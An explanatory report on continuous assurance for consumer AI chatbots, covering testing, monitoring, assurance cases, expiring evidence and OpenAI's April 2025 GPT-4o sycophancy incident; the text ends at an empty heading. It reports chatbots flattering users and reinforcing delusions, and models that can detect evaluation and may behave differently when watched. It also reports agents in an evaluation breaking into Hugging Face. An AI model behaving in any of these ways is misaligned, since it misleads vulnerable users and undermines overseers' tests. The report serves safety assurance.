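# Continuous assurance for consumer AI products: testing, monitoring, correction and audit across the product's life

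## What continuous assurance means and why testing before release is not enough

Continuous assurance means maintaining justified confidence that an AI product behaves acceptably, from before its release until its maker withdraws it. Companies commonly test public chatbots before launch. With continuous assurance, they also measure how the product behaves in real use, follow up complaints, retest after changes, turn failures into new tests, and keep records that an outsider can check.

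An AI product is everything a consumer interacts with when using such a chatbot. It includes the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the maker places ahead of every conversation), the settings, tools such as web search, any memory of past conversations, filters that block some answers, the servers and the interface.

The example assistant is a hypothetical consumer chatbot that has 1,000,000 conversations a day. Its maker has stated a limit of one unsafe answer per 10,000 conversations. At exactly that limit, the assistant gives 100 unsafe answers a day, or 36,500 a year.

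### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and assurance

Before launch, the maker of the example assistant sends it 5,000 prepared prompts, and graders count the unsafe answers. This is an evaluation, a planned test against stated criteria, usually on a fixed set of tasks or prompts. After launch, reviewers grade a random sample of each day's conversations. This is monitoring, which means measuring the product in real use.

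The maker then sets out in a document why it believes the limit holds, citing the test results and daily samples and stating its assumptions, for instance that graders recognise unsafe answers. Such a document is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. The *assurance case* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists its components as a claim, systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Finally, an outside firm regrades some of the conversations, checks that the maker drew the sample at random, and looks for proof that somebody acted on last month's alarm. This is an audit, a systematic examination by someone independent of the work of whether claims, controls and records hold up.

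Assurance is the work of producing and maintaining confidence, which is the purpose of all these activities. NIST, using wording from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved", and notes that it normally applies to specific claims. "The assistant is safe" is too general for anyone to assure in this sense, but "at most one unsafe answer per 10,000 conversations" could be a candidate once the maker has defined what counts as unsafe.

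Writers disagree about where audit ends and assurance begins. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the term "assurance" to accountancy, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it in a similar sense. For them, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the process that produced them and continues throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that other authors use "audit" for both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where auditors examine an organisation's activities, records and technologies as well as its claims. The broader usage suits a product that changes every few weeks, because an auditor who looked only at this month's answers would learn little about how carefully the company will handle next month's version. NIST's *New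 Report*, a summary of its March 2026 study of monitoring, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

### The whole product

Published test scores usually describe a model, but companies release a larger system that includes it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, gives examples of what a good model score leaves out. The system may be able to make payments, or may read material from sources that nobody has vetted. The people who are supposed to approve its actions may wave everything through, and its monitoring may have no owner. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system by assessing one component in isolation.

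Two studies have measured how large the error can be for chatbots by comparing the chat product with the API (application programming interface), the direct connection through which developers, and most researchers, send prompts to a model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, using nine standard tests. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat product, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the app. On a set of language puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored five points higher than Haiku through the API but slightly lower in the app, so a buyer who relied on API scores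 would have chosen the wrong model for that task.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding approximations of the providers' system prompts. For the five models they tried, the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Providers do not disclose whether the app and the API use the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the API score misdescribes the app that consumers use. The researchers had also switched off memory and, wherever the apps allowed it, web search, so the figures leave out two of the features most likely to make one person's chatbot differ from another's.

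Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied conduct instead of accuracy. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour than the API. The sample is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But if the gap can change direction from one model to the next, a company has to test the product itself, because it cannot test the bare model and apply a standard correction.

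### Once round the loop

The assurance loop links the activities described above, so that each one starts from what the previous one found.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Intended uses, known harms, lessons from earlier failures | A limit precise enough to test |
| Test | The limit and one fixed version of the product | Results, with the version and conditions that produced them |
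| Release | Test results and their known gaps | A live version and a list of things to watch |
| Monitoring | Live conversations, complaints, the watch list | Estimates of how often the product fails, and alarms |
| Investigation | An alarm or complaint, with the records behind it | A cause, and an estimate of how many users it reached |
| Change | The cause | A proposed repair, and a list of the earlier evidence it puts in doubt |
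| Learning | The full history of the failure | New test prompts, better monitors, sometimes a revised claim |
| Renewed test | The proposed repair and the enlarged test set | Results for the next release decision |

Suppose daily samples suggest that the example assistant's rate of unsafe answers has risen to three per 10,000 conversations. Investigators find that most of these answers give a wrong dose for a common painkiller, copied from a web page that the search tool keeps fetching. The pre-release test had run with search switched off. Engineers restrict medical searches to vetted sources, the test team adds dosage questions with search switched on, and the repaired version must pass the longer test before release. If the company had blocked only that page, another would probably have caused the same fault.

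Such a process tends to fail at the hand-overs, and definitions of continuous assurance reflect this. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a recurring process that collects evidence, detects failures and routes the information to a responsible owner. If no one is responsible for responding to an alarm, the process stops just as it would without one. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, recommends that each system have a written plan covering its whole life. The plan specifies who monitors the system, how the company tracks reported problems, the deadline for resolving them, and which kinds of change send the system back to the beginning of the process.

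Assurance can be continuous without running every test all the time. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the version it came from, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines controlled by learning software, makes the same distinction between an update that needs only a local recheck and one that undermines several claims at once. For the example assistant, a new colour scheme would leave the safety results valid, while a new model would put nearly all of them in doubt. Srivastava's proposal is plausible and would save a great deal of work, but Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested it empirically.

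### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

Rao, Keller and colleagues published the US government's main statement of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in March 2026. They based it on three workshops and 87 papers. They accept that tests before release are valuable and now common, but object that these mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that AI systems can respond differently to the same input. They therefore consider measurement after release necessary to confirm that the system works as expected, catch unforeseen outputs, and notice what happens when people use it in new settings. They sort this monitoring into six categories and want its findings to inform design and testing.

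Even an honest and careful test can mislead when its prompts don't match real use. Suppose the example assistant gives an unsafe answer in 1 of every 500 conversations about medicines and in 1 of every 100,000 about anything else. If 2% of the test prompts concern medicines, the expected result is 0.5 unsafe answers per 10,000, comfortably inside the limit. If 10% of real conversations concern medicines, the same assistant produces about 2.1 per 10,000, or 209 a day. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times.

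Testing is also difficult because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that conventional software testing assumes the same input will give the same output. When Wang and colleagues repeated each question five times in the chat products, two attempts at the same question differed in correctness about 5% of the time on average, and 9% of the time for the version of ChatGPT with GPT 5.4 Thinking. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer from the example assistant one time in a hundred, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a safe answer, and a tester who tries it fifty times will still miss the fault in about 60% of cases. If 1,000 people a day ask that question, about ten of them will get the unsafe answer.

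Products also change after the test, sometimes without the knowledge of the company that sells them. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider can update a model quietly and alter the behaviour of every application built on it. Kirgis and colleagues appear to have found a case of this. They compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with August results for the same prompts from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. In August harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in method between the two rounds explains the reversal. This change was for the better, but anyone relying on the August test would also have missed a change for the worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions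 can become misleading within days or weeks. The way people use a product changes too. In the example above, the share of medical questions could rise from 2% to 10% in one flu season.

Some harms arise without any single bad answer. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the apps with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation. With ChatGPT-4o, the suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while with ChatGPT-5 they grew more frequent as the simulated user went on. A test that scored only the first few replies would have favoured ChatGPT-4o, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to help people who keep spiralling. The experiment's 20-turn conversations were also short compared with those of heavy users, and it did not cover memory or repeated sessions.

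The example assistant's limit has the same weakness, because it counts unsafe answers one at a time. The assistant could mildly agree with someone's false belief every evening for three weeks without giving any answer that a grader would mark as unsafe, and the count would stay at zero. Better sampling will not fix this, so the maker would instead need a claim about what happens to people over many conversations, and a way to measure it.

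Testing before release can find a fault before it affects any user, which monitoring and other later checks cannot do. This is a good reason to make that testing as demanding as possible.

### Where the idea comes from

Hazardous industries developed the safety case. In parts of aviation, rail and medical devices, a regulator approves a system only when persuaded by a structured argument, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A car, for example, may be safe enough on the road but unsafe on rough ground. Specifying use and environment also suits AI products, whose makers are often tempted to claim safety in general.

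The assumption that a system will not change is a poor fit for consumer AI products. According to *AssuranceOps*, a proposal from the Norwegian certification company DNV, engineers often write assurance cases late and update them by hand only occasionally, so the documents stop matching the system in use. The part of ISO/IEC 15026 that supplies the basic vocabulary of assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering*, also has a scope statement that excludes services "being operated and managed on an ongoing basis", which include consumer chatbots.

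Medicines are monitored after approval because some side effects appear only when a large and mixed population takes the drug. Clinical trials enrol relatively few people, usually without other illnesses. Regulators collect reports from doctors and patients, through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain and MedWatch in the United States, and can also require further studies. Almost the same reasoning applies to chatbots, which are tested on narrow test sets but used by an enormous number of people.

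Chatbots differ from drugs in two ways. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a chatbot's maker can change the chatbot at any time. The maker may also have a record of every conversation, which no drug company has for every dose, but that record usually doesn't show what the user did with the advice. Hospitals that use AI have a similar shortage of reliable data on outcomes, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research. It describes one workaround for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and software compares them with the imaging system's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so someone has to check the monitoring system as well as the imaging system.

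Continuous assurance builds on methods from software engineering. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, developers were converging on DevOps, which joins development with operations and builds automated tests and monitoring into every stage from writing code to running the service. MLOps later extended this to machine-learning systems. A maker of AI products can adopt much of it directly, including automatic tests on every change and monitoring of the live service, but needs to replace the measures. Conventional tools look for crashes, slow responses and outputs that differ from the expected one. When no single expected answer exists, they do not detect an invented drug dose. Rao and colleagues conclude that the inherited tools cover only a small part of the monitoring that advanced AI systems require.

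## Stating what the product must do, and how long the evidence holds

### From an aim to a claim

Suppose the maker of the example assistant promises that it is "safe for teenagers". Nobody can test this promise, because it doesn't specify which harms count, how many bad answers are too many, or whether it covers a 15-year-old using a parent's account.

Makers of medical devices have the same difficulty. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, starts from the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and uses a document to define each vague term. The design document identifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.

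A broad aim usually has to become several claims. DNV gives the example of a self-steering ship that must navigate safely in fog, which depends on both its camera software and its navigation system. "Safe for teenagers" would break up into claims about self-harm, sexual content, dieting and other subjects. For dieting, the maker might write this:

| Part of the claim | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
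| Behaviour | Giving advice that encourages an eating disorder, as defined in a grading guide |
| Users | People aged 13 to 17, whatever age their account shows |
| Product version | Release 12, with web search and memory on |
| Limit | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations about food, weight or exercise |
| Evidence needed | Realistic test conversations, and checks that graders, age estimates and alarms work |
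| Person answerable | The head of youth safety, who can withdraw the release |

The number of harmful answers a limit allows depends heavily on which conversations the maker counts. Suppose teenagers hold 80,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily conversations, and 800 of those concern food, weight or exercise. The general limit of one unsafe answer per 10,000 conversations would allow eight harmful answers a day to teenagers. All eight could fall among those 800 conversations, a rate of one in 100. The limit in the table allows fewer than one a day, or about 290 a year.

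No test can determine whether 290 a year is acceptable, because that is a matter of judgement. Srivastava requires the maker to set the limit before testing so that it can't choose one to fit the results. Some claims don't involve a rate. For example, a single case would disprove a claim that the assistant never shows one teenager's conversations to another user.

### A small assurance case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in an assurance case as the bridge between the evidence and the claim.

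For the dieting claim, the maker's argument has four steps, shown here with invented figures.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Release 12 rarely gives teenagers harmful advice | 3,200 test conversations with the teenage settings on, none graded harmful | Adults wrote the teenagers' messages, all in English, and no conversation lasted more than a day |
| Graders recognise harmful advice | They caught 188 of 200 harmful answers planted among ordinary ones | Most of the planted answers were blatant |
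| The teenage settings reach teenagers | The product recognised 450 of 500 volunteers aged 13 to 17 | The other 50 got the adult settings, which the test did not cover |
| Staff would notice a rise in harmful advice | In a drill, the alarm went off within a day | Staff have held only one drill |

The first two rows barely support the limit. After 3,200 clean conversations, the maker can be 95% confident that graders would flag fewer than 0.94 answers per 1,000. Allowing for the 6% of harmful answers that graders missed raises this to just under 1. If the true miss rate is 10%, which a check of 200 answers cannot rule out, the figure is 1.04, above the limit. Srivastava would then class the claim as unresolved, and under R-BED's rules a company may not fully deploy a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

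A longer test could fix that problem but not the errors in the age estimates, which give one teenager in ten the adult settings. If the assistant gives these teenagers harmful advice in 1 of every 100 conversations about dieting, that alone is enough to reach the limit.

Hawkins wants people writing a case to look for such challenges at every step, while the design can still be changed. They can show that a challenge is mistaken, change the product or the argument, give reasons for trusting the doubtful evidence, or add an operating procedure or monitor for the problem. Here, changing the product may work best. If the maker applied its dieting rules for teenagers to everyone, the claim would no longer depend on guessing ages. In Hawkins's pump example, the search reveals a hazard missing from the maker's list, allergic reactions to the pump's materials.

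Safety engineers call these challenges defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each one, including where it came from and which parts of the argument it affects.

### How evidence ages

The evidence in this case describes Release 12 as it was in the month of the test. The maker will soon change the product, and the model's supplier may do so too. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier's updates invalidate the traditional assumption that a product stays the same after approval.

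Evidence can also become outdated while the product stays the same. A new weight-loss drug or diet craze may fill teenagers' conversations with words that weren't in last spring's test. Users may also find phrasings that get past the filters and share them with each other.

Researchers have paid much less attention to how long evidence holds than to testing itself. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of these, 105 were mainly about behaviour and 14 were mainly about whether validity lasts over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of research, not its quality, but the difference is large.

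Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each claim as often as the things it depends on change, with continuous automated checks for those that change fastest. They also want assurance to lapse automatically after a significant change or a fixed period. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, researchers have yet to develop principled rules for deciding which changes should affect which evidence.

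### A register of expiring evidence

R-BED proposes a set of such rules. Under them, the company keeps a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the version, expiry date and dependencies that Srivastava would attach, as well as the claim, the conditions and date of the test, the remaining uncertainty, an owner and a review date. The company marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral.

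When a component changes, staff classify the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. If the component is critical to a piece of evidence, a patch calls for a review, in which a person confirms that the evidence still holds. A minor change calls for a retest, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. If the component is relevant but not critical, a patch has no effect, a minor change calls for a review, and a major change calls for a retest. If the component is peripheral, a major change calls for a review and smaller changes have no effect.

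In the dieting case, the register would respond to a change of model as follows:

| Evidence | Declared dependencies | Minor update to the model | Entirely new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | Model and system prompt (critical), search tool (relevant) | Retest | Invalid |
| Check on graders | Grading guide (critical), model (relevant) | Review | Retest |
| Check on age estimates | Age-estimation software (critical) | No effect | No effect |
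| Alarm drill | Monitoring set-up (critical), model (peripheral) | No effect | Review |

After a minor update, the maker must repeat the test conversations by a stated deadline. Until then, the old results can support the existing release, but the maker cannot use them to justify anything new, such as opening the assistant to 12-year-olds. Someone also reads some of the updated model's answers to judge whether graders would still recognise harmful advice, but nobody repeats the age check or the drill.

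Switching to an entirely new model immediately invalidates the test results and returns the claim to unresolved. The head of youth safety must then decide whether the product can stay available, and on what terms. The register only records that this decision is needed.

These rules rely on staff knowing what each piece of evidence depends on. Suppose the age-estimation software uses the chat model to guess ages from writing style, but the engineer who filled in the entry did not know this. The table would still show "no effect" for a new model, although every age estimate might have changed. Srivastava regards undeclared dependencies as defects in the record and requires evidence with no declared dependencies to be retested after any change larger than a patch. This safeguard does not cover an entry that lists one dependency but omits another.

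Small changes can also add up. Twenty patches to the search tool could together amount to a new tool, yet all four entries would stay the same. Srivastava acknowledges this and leaves each company to set its own limit on cumulative changes. If a supplier changes the model without notice, staff won't know to update the register, so the review and expiry dates become the main protection. As an illustration, Srivastava suggests a 90-day maximum on permission to operate for the highest-priority risks.

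*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which describes a scheme for autonomous systems, adds an estimate of the work needed to replace each piece of evidence. Software reruns the checks that take little work, while people handle complex or high-impact ones. A chatbot maker could use this idea, since rerunning 3,200 test conversations takes far less work than recruiting 500 teenagers.

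### Estimating the harm from a failure

Two faults that occur equally often can do very different amounts of damage. R-BED therefore includes a formula for the average loss from one kind of failure in one use of the product:

**Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm**

The second factor is the share of failures that cause harm, since a filter, a spending limit or a human reviewer may still prevent harm after the agent fails. Srivastava gives the example of a hypothetical agent that fails in 4% of sessions. If 80% of the failures cause harm, with an average severity of 60 units of money, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 per session. An independent check on the server then cuts the share that cause harm to 1%. The average severity rises to 70, because the harms that still get through are larger, but the expected loss falls to 0.028.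 The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, so a test that counted only its failures would show no improvement.

Each factor needs its own evidence. To estimate the failure rate, the maker needs tests or samples that match real use. To estimate the chance of harm, staff must provoke failures and count how many get past the controls. To assess severity, the maker needs information about what happened to the people affected.

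A chatbot maker will struggle with the last two. A payment system records whether money left the account, but the maker of the example assistant rarely learns whether a teenager followed its advice. At the limit of about 290 harmful answers a year, the assistant would harm about three teenagers if 1% of those answers led to harm, and 58 if 20% did. Without evidence to choose between those percentages, multiplying the factors gives a false impression of precision.

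The formula leaves out several kinds of harm, which R-BED handles separately:

- Harm from intended behaviour. The assistant could meet every claim and still keep a teenager talking until three in the morning.
- Misuse, such as a user who pretends to be writing a novel in order to get a starvation diet. The estimate here needs the chance that someone tries and the chance of success, and people try different things as the defences change.
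- Harms with no price or natural unit of measurement. Srivastava records harm to dignity, autonomy or mental health without converting it to money or adding it up. For teenagers this could be most of the harm.

The expected loss can also be small even when a rare disaster is possible. For serious risks, Srivastava therefore requires at least one scenario in which many things go wrong together, regardless of the expected loss.

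Srivastava reports no empirical validation for the rest of R-BED either, and lists seven untested hypotheses, including whether trained reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence and whether teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost. The public software does not include the register, which exists only as a demonstration with invented data. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

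### Connecting the argument to data from real use

AssuranceOps, DNV's proposal, links the assurance case to the automated process engineers use to train, test and release a model. The team revisits its claims whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives, and engineers use the risk analysis to decide what to test and monitor. AssuranceOps has a broader scope than the register, beginning with what the people affected by a system care about, but its rules for invalidating evidence are less exact. A company could use Srivastava's rules within DNV's process. DNV expects savings because only the affected parts of a system would need new certification, but it gives no measurements.

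Makers of self-driving vehicles have a more developed method. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), is a safety standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires safety performance indicators, which connect the safety case to data from vehicles on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and engineers must revise the case. Smooth cornering, for example, matters to passengers, but a measurement of it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

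The standard does not accept lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, without leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. For the example assistant, confirmed cases of harmful dieting advice would be a lagging indicator, and the share of draft answers about dieting that a filter blocks could be a leading one. A sudden rise in that share might mean that the model had become worse and that only the filter was protecting users.

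One bad event does not necessarily refute a claim about a rate. In Koopman and Kane's example, the limit is one incident per 100 million kilometres, and engineers have to examine the whole fleet's history to know whether an incident was the one allowed. The example assistant could give about 24 harmful answers in a 30-day month and remain within its limit. A newspaper report of one such answer would not disprove the claim, though readers might reasonably object to the limit.

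An indicator can also miss a real problem. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) list eleven ways the method could fail, including warnings that come too late to act on. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor the first. One would detect accidents that happened without warning from any first-layer indicator, and another would detect new violations that arrived before staff had finished analysing the old ones. They have not yet validated this second layer.

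According to UL, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A chatbot maker that copied the method would still have to choose and defend its own thresholds.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, describes as "paper safety" in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He says the manufacturers took four years to write it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had contributed, and 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

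Some critics think the method itself encourages such failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) raised the problem of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a message to a system safety mailing list, argued that a required process avoids this because engineers who must follow it do not choose what to show the regulator.

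A required process helps only if the people who write it already know which hazards to look for. This is a serious weakness for chatbots, whose abilities and faults often become apparent only after training. Leveson's criticism still applies to the example assistant, whose maker has a commercial reason to find that Release 12 is ready.

Wilkinson, in a review also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, answers that British and Australian offshore regulators deal with confirmation bias by challenging each safety case rigorously. Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British system, also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and gas had much higher accident rates under safety cases. Leveson gave no source for that statement, and it does not fit the published North Sea data. Wilkinson's point about regulators is persuasive where an outsider has the skill to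 find a case's weak points and the power to refuse approval, but a company that writes and approves its own case lacks that protection.

Hawkins relies first on the developers to look for reasons their own claims might be false, and then on independent reviewers. The case records the challenges so that reviewers can see which ones the developers considered. This is better than leaving all criticism to the end, but people are often poor critics of their own work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search for challenges can itself suffer from confirmation bias.

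Haddon-Cave concluded that the armed forces should keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, and write them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For a chatbot, those people would include the staff who read complaints and grade conversations. They are likely to know about failures the test team has never thought of.

Even supporters of safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*, concede that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits, though they add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They also find the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved the identification of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But the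 review dealt with perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents. Habli and colleagues want studies that compare safety cases with rival methods, such as detailed prescriptive standards. Without such studies, a chatbot maker cannot know whether a month spent on an assurance case prevents more harm than another month of testing.

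## Testing before release and deciding whether to ship

Before release, someone has to decide from the assurance case whether to ship the new version or hold it back. Some questions will still be open, so the decision depends heavily on which results the company has agreed to treat as decisive and on who can block the release.

### The evidence at the gate

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the maker of ChatGPT took this decision in the spring of 2025. The company drew on several kinds of evidence:

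- Offline evaluations, which involve no real users. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
- Hands-on testing, in which experienced staff talk to the new version at length. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which check how the model answers dangerous requests and questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
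- Red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company play the attacker and try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI did this for its most advanced models and for risky new features.
- Small A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

These methods miss different errors. In the first section, an offline evaluation missed the example assistant's wrong painkiller dose because it was run with search off. A pharmacist trying out the assistant for an afternoon might have found the error. An A/B test probably wouldn't have, because most users who get a clear, confident answer with the wrong dose have no reason to press thumbs-down.

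### Results that can stop a release

A blocking test is one that a version must pass before it ships. A company also tracks other results and tries to improve them over time, but a bad score on those does not delay the release. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress.

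A company can have good reasons to track a test result without letting it block a release. Every test sometimes gives a false alarm. If a company ran 40 independent blocking tests and each wrongly failed a sound version 5% of the time, a sound version would fail at least one of them in 87% of cases. Staff would soon get used to overruling failed tests. But a tracked result is easy to ignore if nobody is accountable for it. One compromise is to let the release go ahead only after a named person has written down why the bad result is acceptable.

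Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. In the dieting claim from the previous section, the head of youth safety could withdraw the release. That authority would be weak if the head of youth safety reported to the manager responsible for the launch date. OpenAI's account doesn't identify anyone with this authority and uses "we" for the decision throughout.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

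Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. For such an update, engineers often tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores given to a model's answers during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Other signals covered qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

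Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable. Memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. In the terms of the previous section, OpenAI had made a claim without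 evidence. Its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. The test could show that users liked the answers, but if users reward flattery, a model that had learned to flatter would also score well.

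The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier and shorter explanation, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not discuss the testers' doubts.

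In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the longer account, Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had used the model. That is right about this case but hard to turn into a rule. Testers who spend weeks with new models will often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every time would rarely ship. A more workable rule would be to investigate when testers feel uneasy. OpenAI's staff could have spent a few days writing prompts that invite flattery and comparing how the old and new versions responded.

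### What became of the promised reforms

OpenAI promised several changes. The best later evidence of them is its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its new flagship model that September.

| Promise in May 2025 | What OpenAI reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even on qualitative evidence | Blocking alignment tests, which check for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, before staff could use the model |
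| Add tests for sycophancy and improve offline evaluations | Long simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, and tests built from factual errors that ChatGPT users had reported |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch | A release in stages |
| Explain known limitations, even for small updates | Published weaknesses and a log of corrections |

The tests for emotional reliance are progress, because OpenAI said in 2025 that its work on this subject was not yet part of its release process. A second AI model plays a difficult user, the conversation develops in response to the tested model's answers, and graders check every reply, not just the last one. This can reveal some of the slowly developing harms that single-answer tests miss. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

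The evidence on whether a bad test result would block a release is less clear. OpenAI introduced the new blocking tests because of Astra's ability to hack computer systems, after agents in one of its own evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These tests protect against a different danger from the one in April 2025. Publishing a good score for emotional reliance does not show that a bad score would have stopped the launch.

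The staged release only partly resembles the trial OpenAI had promised. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Early access may bring in useful complaints, but it differs from asking volunteers for their opinion before deciding whether to launch.

Astra was also a major launch, with a long public report. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was routine, and OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. To know whether the reforms work, an outsider would need to see how OpenAI decides whether to release the next routine change to ChatGPT's personality.

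### How many clean tests are enough

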